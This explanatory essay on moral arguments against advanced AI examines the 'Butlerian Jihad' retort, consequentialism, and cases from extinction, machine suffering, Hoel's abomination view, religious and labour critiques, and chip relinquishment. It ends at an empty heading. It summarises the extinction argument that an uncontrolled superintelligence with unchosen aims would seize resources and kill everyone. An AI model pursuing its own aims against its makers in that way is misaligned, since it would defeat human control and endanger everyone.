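# Would a moral case against advanced AI require abandoning the technology, and is "doing what works" the right test of ethical action?

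## What do the two arguments say, and where do they come from?

Some critics of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hold that building it is gravely wrong, because it might kill or enslave people, or for reasons that have little to do with safety. Advanced AI means systems at least as capable as the best of today's, up to superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Others sometimes reply that if these critics really believed what they say, they would have to oppose far more than a handful of AI companies. AI runs on computers, and anyone with enough computing power can sooner or later build it, so on this view a consistent opponent of AI should campaign to get rid of computers altogether. In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), such a crusade against computing is called the Butlerian Jihad.

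One answer to the retort comes from consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends only on how good its consequences are. On this argument, an action is moral only if it improves the world. A campaign against computing would fail, so it would improve nothing. A critic can therefore believe that advanced AI is gravely wrong without having to campaign against computing.

Each argument takes a few sentences to state, and people tend to skip many of its disputable steps.

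### The crusade argument, step by step

In full, the crusade argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI is gravely wrong or gravely dangerous.
2. We must stop grave wrongs and grave dangers.
3. The only way to stop advanced AI is to stop computing.
4. So we must stop computing.

Premise 1 combines two objections. Someone who fears that a superintelligence would kill everyone has no reason to object to a chess program, but someone who thinks it wrong to create a machine that can suffer might object even to a fairly small system, if that system could suffer. How much would have to be stopped therefore depends on exactly what the moral cases against advanced AI condemn.

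Premise 3 is a claim about chips, factories and the amount of computing power that AI needs, and it extends the argument from AI to computers in general. A critic who thinks that a treaty on very large data centres would be enough can accept premises 1 and 2 without accepting the conclusion. Whether stopping advanced AI would mean giving up computers is mostly a factual question, which moral conviction doesn't settle.

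Premise 2 is about what "we" ought to do, so it doesn't establish what any one person must or may do, though it sounds like a truism and is naturally heard as "I must act." If a factory is poisoning a river, the town ought to stop it, but it doesn't follow that each resident must stop it single-handed, or that any resident may burn the factory down. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that "we" must relinquish certain technologies. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in reply in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length paper on how to build AI that would treat humans well. He argued that Joy's use of "we" assumed a social unity humanity does not have. If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he said, "we" could also end world hunger, and much more easily.

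The argument also relies on the unstated step that if we must do something, and only one means will achieve it, we must use that means. This is usually true. If a parent must get a sick child to hospital and the only open road is the long one, the parent must take the long road. But if the only way to get there is to run over a pedestrian, the parent no longer has a duty to get there, even though the child's illness is still serious. Whether someone who accepts the case against AI must take extreme action therefore depends on this step as much as on premise 2.

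### Two ways to use the same argument

A reader who is sure of the premises will accept the conclusion, but one who is sure that the conclusion is absurd will reject a premise instead. The four lines contain no reason to start from the premises rather than the conclusion.

Very few people accept the conclusion as it stands, and many who borrow Herbert's name for it want something smaller. Settecase (2024), in *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, answered yes, but he meant shunning generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Erik Hoel's essay calling for a "Butlerian Jihad against AI", to which de Vries replied in *A Proposal to ban AI research as “A Sound of Thunder”*, proposed banning AI research. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, asked for a pause of "a few centuries" on the same research. That is an enormous demand, but it would leave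 ordinary computers running.

McBryde (2026), in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, reported that the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat service Discord. A username is poor evidence of anyone's reasoning, and his parents said he was in a mental health crisis. He had taken part in the forums of the campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI, which distanced themselves from the attack.

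It is more common to work backwards, from the actions a moral case seems to require to a judgement of the case or the people making it. By 2023 Yudkowsky favoured a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and he wrote that governments should be willing to enforce one by airstrike on a rogue data centre. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, says that sympathetic listeners should have stopped agreeing at that point, and that Yudkowsky would risk dooming humanity for real to prevent a doom that is still theoretical. A reader commenting on the Human Progress newsletter thought the proposal should have ended Yudkowsky's career, but granted that many who share his fears are sincere. Others infer that the critics of AI don't believe their own case, because they have not mounted a crusade.

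The backward inference proves less than its users tend to assume. If the conclusion is false and the unstated step about means holds, then at least one premise is false, but the inference doesn't show which. Rejecting premise 1 requires separate grounds for thinking that premises 2 and 3 are true, and premise 3 looks like the easier one to give up, because airstrikes on a few data centres, whatever else is wrong with them, would not abolish computing. Haldar has a better point about confidence, which is that the more certain and immediate the harm a remedy would do, the surer one should be of the harm it prevents. That is a reason to doubt the remedy, and perhaps to recheck the evidence for the danger, but not yet a reason to think the danger unreal.

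A person can also reject a crusade against AI and still worry about the technology. James Poulos did so on religious and historical grounds in Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, after readers of his book had assumed he favoured one. He argued that wars their leaders treat as sacred and existential have led to the slaughter of millions over the past five hundred years, and he preferred that people freely press the "off" button. His argument does not depend on predicting that a war on the machines would be lost.

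### The objection from failure

The consequentialist objection does depend on that prediction. Continuing the numbering, it runs:

5. An action is moral only if it improves the world.
6. A crusade against computing would fail, and so would not improve the world.
7. So a crusade against computing is not moral.

Premise 5 is the effectiveness test, that an action is moral *only if* it improves the world. It is far from obvious whether the test is true, and it is easy to confuse with the claim that an action is moral *if* it improves the world. The test makes improvement necessary but not sufficient. People who say that ethics is about "doing what works" often seem to mean both claims, which need separate arguments. The test also applies to people who aren't campaigning for anything. For example, an engineer might turn down a job at an AI company, which then hires the next applicant. If the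 refusal changed nothing, it appears to earn no moral credit under premise 5, and many people will feel that this is wrong.

Premise 6 contains a prediction, that nobody could rid the world of computers, and an inference from it. The prediction is hard to dispute, but the inference is weaker. A campaign that misses its stated goal can still do some good, for instance by delaying what it set out to prevent, or it can leave things worse than before.

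In 2001 Yudkowsky argued for the second outcome, and his reasoning supports a premise in each of the two arguments. He wrote that building AI takes less skill as computing power grows. A ban on AI alone would only postpone it while chips kept improving, until AI came within reach of noncompliant nations, then smaller factions, then "a lone hacker in a basement". This is close to premise 3, because a lasting halt to AI would require halting the improvement of computers. He also made the prediction in premise 6, writing that before anyone claimed to be able to turn the whole planet away from computing, he would like to see them get rid of nuclear weapons as a test case. He added that a ban with only partial reach would drive AI projects out of public view and give the lead to whoever ignored it, probably people who cared less about safety.

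When he made this judgement, his own institute was trying to build a safe AI first, and he thought that speeding up the right project was the best policy available. His later support for a worldwide halt shows that people can change their minds about what is feasible or worth trying without becoming less worried about AI. People who support the protests also complain about failure. In the September 2026 podcast episode *Whither the Butlerian Jihad?*, CounterVortex welcomed the growing movement against AI and described some other responses as "counter-productive adventurism".

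Even if the objection succeeds completely, it does not affect premise 1. Advanced AI could be as wrong as its harshest critics think, and the crusade could still be a mistake. If somebody found a way to make the crusade work, premise 6 would fail and the objection would no longer count against the crusade, though Poulos would still have an argument against it.

### From Butler's letter to *Dune*

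The idea of a war on machines is much older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter under the heading "Darwin among the Machines". Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer and later a novelist, wrote it under the name Cellarius. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints the text. Butler suggested that machines develop much as species do, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection. Watches, in his account, descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century roughly as small modern vertebrates descended from large extinct ones. He wrote that people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He predicted that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to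 humans.

Butler called for an immediate "war to the death" against every machine and a return to humanity's primeval condition. The letter is not entirely serious, and it includes a joke about courtship between steam engines. The remedy also fits oddly with his predictions. He expected machines to treat people kindly, since they would need people to feed and repair them, and he thought humans would probably be better off tame than wild. His objection is to machines ruling over humans, so the letter gives no reason for war if only welfare counts.

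Butler also anticipated the objection from failure. He wrote that if anyone says destroying the machines is impossible, this proves that the mischief is already done and that our servitude has begun. Dependence on machines may well be a sign of how bad things are, which would support premise 1, but it doesn't show that people ought to fight a war they cannot win.

He returned to the theme in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that had long ago destroyed most of its machinery. The narrator finds and translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to do this, which takes up three chapters. The Erewhonians had trouble deciding which machines to destroy. They spared those more than 271 years old, a cut-off they agreed on only after years of arguing over a washerwoman's mangle.

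Herbert invented his crusade about a century after the letter. Many readers take its name as a nod to Butler, though Pessimists Archive says only that the letter "is thought to have inspired" it. The crusade is far in the past when *Dune* begins. The novel's glossary defines it as "the crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots", and its surviving commandment is "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The crusade targeted computers generally, but the commandment forbids imitations of the mind, which an ordinary calculator hardly is. Premise 3 has to bridge that gap. In a passage that Settecase quotes, Herbert's character the Reverend Mother Mohiam says the text should have forbidden machines that "counterfeit" a human mind.

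Mohiam also explains that people revolted against enslavement by other people, not extermination by robots. Men had handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, she says, but "that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them." Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* says that humanity in the story feared the people who designed and controlled the machines more than it feared the machines. On that reading, the grave wrong is a form of rule, which could conceivably be ended by taking the machines from their owners or sharing them out, without destroying them. Herbert himself did not oppose computers, and in 1980 he published a guide to using them at home. In Popular Science's view, the revolt was more a convenient way to remove AI from a story about human power than a warning.

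The humans in *Dune* win their crusade, but the story is a bleak model of success. Labatut (2024), in *The Gods of Logic*, describes almost a hundred years of destruction and a death toll that permanently scarred humanity. *Dune* leaves open whether a victory with such losses improved the world, which makes it a harder case for the effectiveness test than a crusade that fails.

### Consequences, constraints and three moral verdicts

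Consequentialist views differ over what makes consequences good and whether an act has to be the best one available, but they all base right and wrong on consequences. For example, you may have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you come across a cyclist with a broken leg. A consequentialist compares how things would go if you stayed with how they would go if you left. The promise counts only through its effects, such as the friend's disappointment and the damage to trust. If staying does more good even after counting those effects, it is the right thing to do.

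Many people believe in moral constraints, which are rules against certain kinds of act, such as killing the innocent, that hold even when breaking them would do more good. For example, a teacher might be able to end a run of thefts, and perhaps reduce the total misery in the school, by publicly punishing a pupil she knows to be innocent. Most people still think she must not do it, because of what she would be doing to that child. In the case of AI, constraints may forbid violence against engineers even if it would succeed, and may also forbid an engineer to help build something monstrous even if it will get built anyway.

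The remaining distinction is between wrong, permitted and required acts. An act is required if not doing it would be wrong. Repaying borrowed money when you easily can is required, because keeping it would be wrong. Having tea instead of coffee is permitted but not required. Giving a kidney to a stranger is also permitted, and admirable, but hardly anyone thinks it is required. All required acts are permitted, but many permitted acts, including some of the best, are not required.

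Premises 5 and 7 depend on the word "moral", which shifts between these verdicts. Saying that a crusade against computing is "not moral" might mean that nobody is required to join it, or that joining it would be wrong. The crusade argument concludes that the crusade is required, so its opponent only needs to show that it isn't. A modest principle would be enough, such as that nobody has to take part in a ruinous campaign that will achieve nothing. Premise 5 claims much more. If "moral" there means "permitted", the premise implies that every act that leaves the world no better than before is wrong, which may include spending an idle afternoon in the garden.

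## What exactly do the moral cases against advanced AI condemn?

People who accept premise 1 of the crusade argument object to different things, and some would be content with a fairly small change. Their moral cases differ in breadth as well as in strength. A case is strong if the thing condemned would be very bad and there are good reasons to think so. It is broad if those reasons apply to many kinds of system or activity.

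Someone can be certain that cloning a human being is monstrous and still not object to cloning yeast. An essay in Compact, an American political magazine, points out that regulation and custom severely limit human cloning, although it is one of the great technical feats of modern bioscience. Few people see those limits as opposition to biology itself.

### Extinction

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares set out the best-known version of the extinction case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot reliably choose an AI system's aims, because they train it on data instead of writing out its behaviour. A superintelligence with aims its makers did not choose would have its own uses for the matter and energy that people live on, and would be able to take them. Nobody would survive to make a second attempt. If it is also wrong to do something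 that will probably kill everyone when one could choose not to, then building such a system is wrong.

Few people dispute the moral premise, so the argument is mostly about the factual ones. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, observed that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days, which he blamed on vague theoretical assumptions, the worldviews of people working among unknowns, and opportunism. Nobody has examined a superintelligence, so a sceptic can fairly say that claims about what one would do are extrapolations. Yudkowsky's certainty leaves him open to this objection. In a 2023 article for Time, he called the death of everyone on Earth "the obvious thing that would happen" (quoted in BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them*, 2023).

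The moral case does not require that certainty. At a 5 per cent chance of extinction, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is 400 million, and no government would license a power station with those odds. A record of bad forecasts is a reason to lower the estimate, but a sceptic who wants to lower it so far that it stops mattering needs an argument about superintelligence itself, not only about the people who make predictions. Some of those people also lead the industry, and in 2023 a group of them ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war, a warning that Hoel took up in The Intrinsic Perspective.

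If building superintelligence would almost surely kill everyone, its possible benefits are irrelevant. But a critic who retreats from near-certainty to a 5 per cent chance of that outcome has to weigh those benefits against the risk.

Yudkowsky also made his prediction conditional, writing that everyone would die if somebody built superhuman AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". The extinction case is therefore an objection to building a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. It would not apply to a superintelligence that its makers could control, and it does not apply to systems too weak to threaten anyone.

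Public demands based on the extinction case often have the same form. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) reports that more than 30,000 people signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Mindplex considers even this dangerous, but signatories can keep using a search engine without contradicting the statement. US Senator Bernie Sanders, who has also cited the risk to the human race, has introduced legislation to stop the construction of new AI data centres until strong national safeguards are in place, according to Human Progress' *The AI Debate*. His bill would stop more than the extinction case condemns, since a data centre can also run ordinary chatbots. Lawmakers may want a broader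 ban, a treaty or controls on chips to help prevent the wrong, but not everything these measures restrict is part of that wrong.

### Machines that suffer

In "AAAI: an Argument Against Artificial Intelligence", Beckers (2017) started from the opposite worry, that people might do something terrible to the machines. He defined "supersuffering" as suffering greater than that of all living humans combined. He claimed only that AI supersuffering was possible, by which he meant that its probability was above zero. He did not predict that any AI would supersuffer, and he was not convinced that the notion made sense.

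One of Beckers's examples is a programming error. Engineers want to adjust how much pain an AI feels, so they simulate a million situations in which something might hurt it, within a fraction of a second. They set the pain very low, but a bug multiplies it by a thousand. Beckers also adopts a principle from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that what matters morally is how long an experience lasts for the one having it. A fast machine might therefore live through years of agony in an experiment that went wrong for a few seconds.

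He then compares this possibility with the benefits of AI to people, and puts the comparison as an inequality:

P(SS) × Suf ≫ E(HP)

P(SS) is the probability that an AI will supersuffer, given that someone has built one. Suf is the least amount of suffering that counts as supersuffering, and E(HP) is the expected overall increase in human pleasure from having AI. The symbol ≫ means "is much greater than".

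A probability above zero doesn't establish the inequality. Suppose that Suf is 1 and that the expected benefit to people, on the same scale, is 0.001. P(SS) then has to be well above one in a thousand, and a probability of one in a billion falls short by a factor of a million. Beckers anticipated this objection and replied that rejecting the inequality would take a more precise estimate of P(SS) than any evidence could support, but accepting it takes an estimate too. He argues more convincingly that the same fault could affect many copies of an AI at once, which raises the amount at stake, and that any chance of human extinction lowers E(HP). Someone who expects little good from AI needs only a small P(SS) to agree with him.

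This step also determines how broad the case is. Nobody can prove that a spreadsheet has exactly zero chance of suffering, so if any chance above zero were enough, the argument would give critics a reason to oppose ordinary computers as well as AI. A realistic threshold for the probability removes that reason.

An optimist could answer that an AI might just as well experience enormous pleasure. Beckers responds that causing someone a given amount of suffering deserves more blame than causing the same amount of pleasure deserves praise, and that the gap widens as the amounts grow. He imagines a button that is equally likely to break a random person's leg or heal someone's broken leg, and says pressing it would be immoral. He grants that a strict utilitarian, who simply adds up pleasure and suffering, could reject this principle, and that the argument would then fail.

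Parents take a comparable gamble. In his reply to Hoel, de Vries noted that some children are born terminally ill, yet hardly anyone concludes that people should stop having children. Beckers thinks AI is special because humanity can be certain of avoiding the harm by not doing the research. But a couple can also be certain of avoiding a child's suffering by not having one. A better answer for Beckers is that no child could suffer more than everyone alive put together, but then the argument again depends on how probable supersuffering is.

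Beckers concludes that humanity should not attempt to create an AI, but his premises support only the narrower conclusion that humanity should not create an AI that could suffer terribly. Bryson (2015) argues for a similar limit in *clones should not be slaves*. She agrees that nobody should own a moral subject, a being whose interests count in their own right. Since people will own whatever they manufacture, she argues, they should build robots without the traits that make something a moral subject, and she holds that intelligence alone is not such a trait. In a 2021 paper, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on "synthetic phenomenology", or artificially created conscious experience. It would cover research that directly aims at machine consciousness or knowingly risks it. If researchers can't tell which systems might be conscious, many projects could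 count as taking that risk.

Beckers's conclusion is also about humanity, not individuals. He thought enough people would probably keep building AI whatever anyone argued, and that the least scrupulous researchers would be the last to leave. If so, a researcher who accepts his argument may have a duty to stay in the field and make supersuffering less likely. He called the assumption plausible but did not defend it.

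### Abominations

Hoel's 2021 essay proposed a ban on AI research "by treating it like human-animal hybrids". Most people who heard that a laboratory wanted to grow a half-human, half-pig creature would think that nobody should make it, without first asking about the medical benefits. Hoel wanted the same response to strong AI, meaning AI with broad, human-like intelligence rather than skill at particular tasks. In a passage that a reader quotes in The Intrinsic Perspective, he called strong AI "immoral in and of itself" and asked what anyone would do with it except keep robotic slaves.

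He also distrusted calculations of expected value, which multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results. He wrote that there is as good an argument for an AI utopia of great hospitals and endless leisure as for a dystopia in which robots hunt people to death. If so, the calculation can produce almost any result one wants.

Calling advanced AI an "abomination" may express only disgust, which has often misled people. One reader of the essay pointed out that opponents of embryonic stem cell research had used the same kind of argument. Hoel makes a more considered argument in his 2022 essay *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*. He treats keeping humanity human as a moral axiom, not derived from happiness or survival. In support, he argues that human ethics would no longer make sense for a sufficiently inhuman civilization. Murder, for example, would mean little to a digital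 mind that could copy itself without limit. A future civilization would pass his proposed "Shakespeare Test" if it could still appreciate Shakespeare's plays and find its own life reflected in them.

Every moral view needs a starting point, such as the belief that suffering is bad, which almost everyone shares. Hoel's axiom will persuade people who already find it plausible, but it is less likely to persuade anyone who thinks a strange civilization might also be a good one.

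The role of consciousness in Hoel's case is also unclear. In his 2021 essay, he would have required companies to show that an AI was "absolutely not conscious in the way humans are". In his 2022 essay, he condemns intelligent machines that are not conscious, calling them abominations because they would replace conscious beings with nothing. He thinks such machines are likely, and appeals to the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written Chinese messages by following rule books. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, fewer than 18 per cent said that the room understands Chinese. The survey is good evidence of philosophers' views on the room, but weak evidence about real machines. If Hoel condemns strong AI whether or not it is conscious, his objection is really to general intelligence in a machine.

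Hoel's proposal covers much less than all AI research, despite the title. A company would have to show that its system was specialised in some fundamental way and could not pass certain general tests. When a reader objected that most AI was just fancy statistics, Hoel replied that almost all current systems were weak and that he had deliberately separated these from general ones. He allowed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was at least moving towards generality. Today's leading systems are far more general, so the same proposal would now threaten products in everyday use, though a program that only plays chess would still be allowed.

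De Vries accepted that people shouldn't create abominations but thought the proposal unworkable. A company can only find out whether an AI can pass a forbidden test by giving it the test, and if it passes, the company has already made what it was not supposed to make. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness either. He argued that the only sure protection would therefore be a ban on all AI research, which has practically no chance of happening. He also cited Ryota Kanai, who proposed enabling AI systems to report on their own internal states so that they could explain their decisions. Such introspection is one of the main functions of consciousness, so a ban on conscious machines might also rule out accountable ones.

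The objection works well against the consciousness requirement. It works less well against the requirement that a system be specialised, because a company knows a good deal about what it has trained a system to do and can test small versions first. Drug companies, too, can discover some side effects only by giving people the drug, and no one concludes that the only safe policy is to ban chemistry. But the comparison doesn't help Hoel much, because if creating the system is itself wrong, testing it afterwards can't prevent that wrong.

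### Toil, work and liberty

Most religious and humanist critics object to what people do with AI, or stop doing because of it. Their objections can still apply to a system that is safe and feels nothing.

In January 2026, Haredi rabbis met in Lakewood, New Jersey. Haredim are Orthodox Jews who interpret Jewish law strictly. According to The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI*, the rabbis planned a communal fast and discussed how to eliminate AI from schools and homes. Elders of four Hasidic dynasties attended, but Orthodox Judaism has no central authority, so the outcome did not bind all Haredim. The rabbis argued that studying the Torah requires *ameilut*, or toil, and that a machine cannot perform a commandment for someone.

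Many Orthodox Jews disagree with the attempted ban. The Orthodox Union, a large American organisation, is developing AI study apps, and some other Haredi groups mocked the ban. A woman on an Orthodox forum wrote that she couldn't believe God would rather she were "completely dysfunctional" than use the tool. The rabbis have a good reply when it comes to study. Paying a neighbour to jog for you gives you no exercise, and if toil is part of the commandment to study, having AI do the work doesn't fulfil it. But this reply doesn't answer the woman on the forum, where other users said that AI had prompted them to see a doctor or a dentist. The argument from toil is an objection only to handing over tasks whose point lies in the effort, so it doesn't apply to tasks like booking a dentist's appointment.

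Other Jewish objections have different targets. In May the head of the Satmar Hasidic dynasty told his followers to avoid phones with preinstalled AI apps, because they gave access to "impurity" within a moment. Rabbi Danya Ruttenberg has argued that Jews should be able to refuse to use AI at work. One of her reasons is that companies trained their models on other people's work without permission or payment, and Jewish law forbids benefiting from stolen goods. Paying for the training data would answer that objection, but not her complaint about the environmental damage from data centres.

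In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a teaching letter signed on 15 May, Pope Leo XIV (2026) is concerned with work of every kind. He calls work "a fundamental good for the person" (quoted in Business Today's *Pope Leo XIV warns AI could deepen inequality, erase human dignity*). He argues that a technically advanced society with jobs for only a few would condemn many people to "forced inactivity", without responsibility or daily tasks, and that this would impoverish them as human beings (quoted in Common Dreams' *In First Encyclical, Pope Leo Warns Against Unrestrained AI*). On his view, an income would not make up for that loss, though an economist might object that nobody would lose anything if machines did the work and governments shared out the proceeds. It is less clear whether this is a loss for everyone, since many people retire gladly, though usually by choice and after a working life.

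Leo condemns choices that systematically sacrifice jobs for profit. He also writes that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable. DT Next's *Pope Leo XIV's defense of humanity* reports his concern for the millions of people who label data and screen disturbing material, and his view that an AI industry dependent on new forms of subordination contradicts human dignity. These objections do not amount to rejecting the technology. According to Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical*, he asks what kind of society people are building with technology, and denies that the first choice is whether to say yes or no to it. The Boston Pilot's *'Magnifica Humanitas'* reports him saying that calling at times for slower adoption does not mean opposing progress.

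The essay in Compact makes a secular and considerably more demanding case, based on liberty. Governments respect their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue often don't show that respect, and the essay argues that AI could put every state in the same position. If machines did the work and the fighting, citizens would "become subjects". The essay adds that chatbots which imitate human personality and emotion are already unsettling people's psychology and social life, and that this would continue even if AI were guaranteed to be safe. It calls for limits on such human-like AI throughout civil society and an end to the pursuit of superintelligence.

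Defenders of AI reply that people said similar things about railways and factories, and that society adapted. The essay answers that earlier inventions made particular material processes more efficient, whereas AI companies expect their systems to surpass people at thinking and creating in general. It also notes that a country could raise its output by bringing back child labour but rightly does not, which shows that a society may refuse something profitable. Whether AI is comparable to child labour depends on harms that are still partly forecasts.

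The essay also responds to an argument related to the crusade argument. It calls it "moral blackmail" to insinuate that anyone who objects to AI must want to give up modern medicine or mass production. The essay's demands would disrupt a large industry, but they wouldn't affect X-ray machines.

### The benefits forgone

A narrow ban gives up fewer benefits than a broad one, but people who object to bans by citing lost benefits often ignore the difference. De Vries estimated that self-driving cars would save at least 135,000 lives a year, assuming that automation would prevent a tenth of road deaths, which numbered roughly 1.35 million in 2016. His estimate is a serious objection to banning all AI research but hardly one to banning superintelligence, because a car doesn't need to be better than the best humans in practically every field to drive itself. Even Hoel's proposal might allow a system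 that can only drive.

De Vries also counts as a loss the happy lives that future AIs will never have if nobody builds them. Hoel, replying to a reader who had a similar thought, said he wasn't sure that sentience is good in itself. It is also doubtful that anyone can owe a being its own creation.

A ban on superintelligence could forgo far larger benefits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of "fixing the climate" and "massive prosperity". *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, disputes that we have good reason to expect these benefits soon. It argues that intelligence is not a single scale on which more is always better. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit different lives, so calling a machine more intelligent doesn't tell us which problems it could solve. A machine with every ability at its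 maximum might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing time that its advice on the climate came too late. A more limited machine might be useful, but enthusiasts rarely explain how its abilities would end poverty or global warming.

The chapter's technical doubts draw on studies of AI systems from 2024 and earlier, and would need checking against current systems. Its complaint about the missing explanation is more durable, since people often fail to solve such problems even when they know roughly what to do. The chapter still grants that human-level AI could be valuable enough to justify some risks.

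Scepticism about the benefits also somewhat weakens the extinction case. A machine that can't repair the climate may not be able to kill everyone either. But the doubt about extinction is weaker than the doubt about benefits, because destroying something usually takes less skill than repairing it.

Supporters of a ban can also argue that it would only postpone AI's benefits. In his comment in The Intrinsic Perspective asking for a pause of a few centuries, Geoffrey Miller wrote that the upside of AI would still be there in a hundred or a thousand years. Humanity could still benefit then, but nearly everyone now alive would miss out. Miller conceded that AI might help living people "to some degree". That concession is very large if superintelligence could cure most diseases within decades, but modest if the draft chapter is right.

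### Strong cases and broad cases

The extinction case and the suffering case give no reason to object to a superintelligence that feels nothing and that its makers fully control, but Hoel and Compact would still condemn it. A small program on a laboratory computer that can feel severe pain, but can do nothing else of interest, threatens nobody's life, job or liberty, yet it is exactly what Beckers and Metzinger say people must not make. A translation program that puts translators out of work may trouble Leo XIV, depending on how employers use it, but it poses no risk of extinction.

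Strengthening any of these cases would not by itself make it apply to more technologies. If someone proved that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, the case against building one would be about as strong as a moral case can be, but it would still give no reason to object to spreadsheets. Butler's half-serious call for war on every machine was very broad, but his argument for it was weak.

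The strength of an objection affects its breadth indirectly when people are unsure where the danger begins. Parents of a child with a severe nut allergy may avoid biscuits from any factory that handles nuts. They avoid more foods the worse the allergy is, but they still feed the child. Likewise, a critic who thinks AI might kill everyone, or might itself suffer terribly, has a reason to leave a wide margin of safety, perhaps by opposing some systems that are in fact harmless. How wide that margin should be depends on how bad the harm would be and on what people can detect and enforce.

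The table gives the narrowest remedy for each case, without any such margin.

| Moral case | Thing condemned | Narrowest remedy that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Building a superintelligence before anyone can control it | A ban on superintelligence until its makers can show that they can control it |
| Suffering (Beckers, Metzinger) | Creating machines that might be conscious and suffer | A ban on building systems with a realistic chance of suffering |
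| Abomination (Hoel) | Machines with general, human-like intelligence, conscious or not | A ban on general AI that allows specialised systems |
| Toil (the Lakewood rabbis) | Automating study whose value lies in the effort | A community rule against using AI for that study |
| Theft (Ruttenberg) | Using models trained on other people's work without permission or payment | Permission from the authors, and payment |
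| Work and dignity (Leo XIV) | Sacrificing jobs for profit, exploiting hidden workers, and handing war over to algorithms | Labour protections, limits on military AI, and slower adoption where needed |
| Liberty (Compact) | The spread of human-like generative AI, and the pursuit of superintelligence | Limits on human-like AI in civil society, and an end to work on superintelligence |

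## Would stopping advanced AI mean giving up computers?

Premise 3 of the crusade argument is that the only way to stop advanced AI is to stop computing. Most people who wanted to stop a dangerous technology have instead looked for a part of it that people could give up without losing the rest, though they have disagreed about how large that part must be.

### Early proposals for giving up technology

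In a 2000 essay for Wired, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up the development of a technology, in whole or in part. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics because each might produce things that copy themselves and spread out of control. He wanted to limit the most dangerous work by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, but he didn't want to give up computers. He worked on making software more reliable, and wrote that he would have to stop if he came to believe this made the world worse. He could imagine reaching that conclusion but had not yet done so.

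Joy also argued that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to check that people are obeying a ban. He thought the nuclear case had been fairly simple, because military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and inspectors could measure radioactivity. The uses of the newer technologies he discussed were harder to separate, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy that inspections would bring. His rule is a good test of premise 3. Inspectors can stop the training of a superintelligence without restricting payroll computers only if they can tell the two kinds of machine apart. Otherwise, they have to control both or neither.

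The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had helped to alarm Joy, replied the same year in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He shared Joy's fears but refused to give up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology results from many unrelated efforts to make things smaller, so nobody could cancel it as a single project, and that a ban would push the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a professional rule against building devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

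In the same article, Kurzweil quoted Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who made an argument close to premise 3. Kaczynski, who sent people bombs in a campaign against industrial society, held that modern technology is a single system, so nobody can remove the bad parts and keep the good ones. Advanced medicine, for instance, depends on chemistry, physics and computer science. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and risks were deeply entangled, but he thought the benefits were worth it. Yet his own proposal, that nanotechnologists give up self-copying devices and keep the rest of their field, works only if at least one bad part can be removed. He gave no equivalent rule for AI.

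Yudkowsky also objected in 2001 that if AI were banned but chips kept improving, AI would become easier to build, perhaps so easy that somebody would eventually do it by accident. But faster chips would not help anyone work out how to make an AI friendly to people, he argued, because that was a problem of understanding.

This is a good argument against that kind of ban. It doesn't apply to a ban that also holds back computing power, but Yudkowsky thought holding back computing power wasn't feasible.

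In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, Berglas (2008) called for a moratorium on faster computers. He thought that stopping programmers was hopeless because, once AI was close, a small team anywhere in the world could finish it. Chips are easier to control because making them takes large investments, very pure silicon and extremely precise machinery. He compared them with the fuel for nuclear weapons, which governments can control because it is much harder to make than the bomb itself. Since he feared that existing computers were already almost powerful enough for AI, he added that people should ideally make new processors weaker and destroy the old ones.

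Even this would not have abolished computing. Berglas would have kept machines about as powerful as a 1990 desktop computer, which he said could run nearly all of our most useful applications, except perhaps games with very good graphics. He underestimated the loss. A machine like that can run a spreadsheet, but not a video call or a modern weather forecast.

Yudkowsky and Berglas worried about AI on ordinary computers, but developers of the most capable systems have needed thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A ban can therefore be much narrower than either expected, at least for now.

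### How a narrow ban would work

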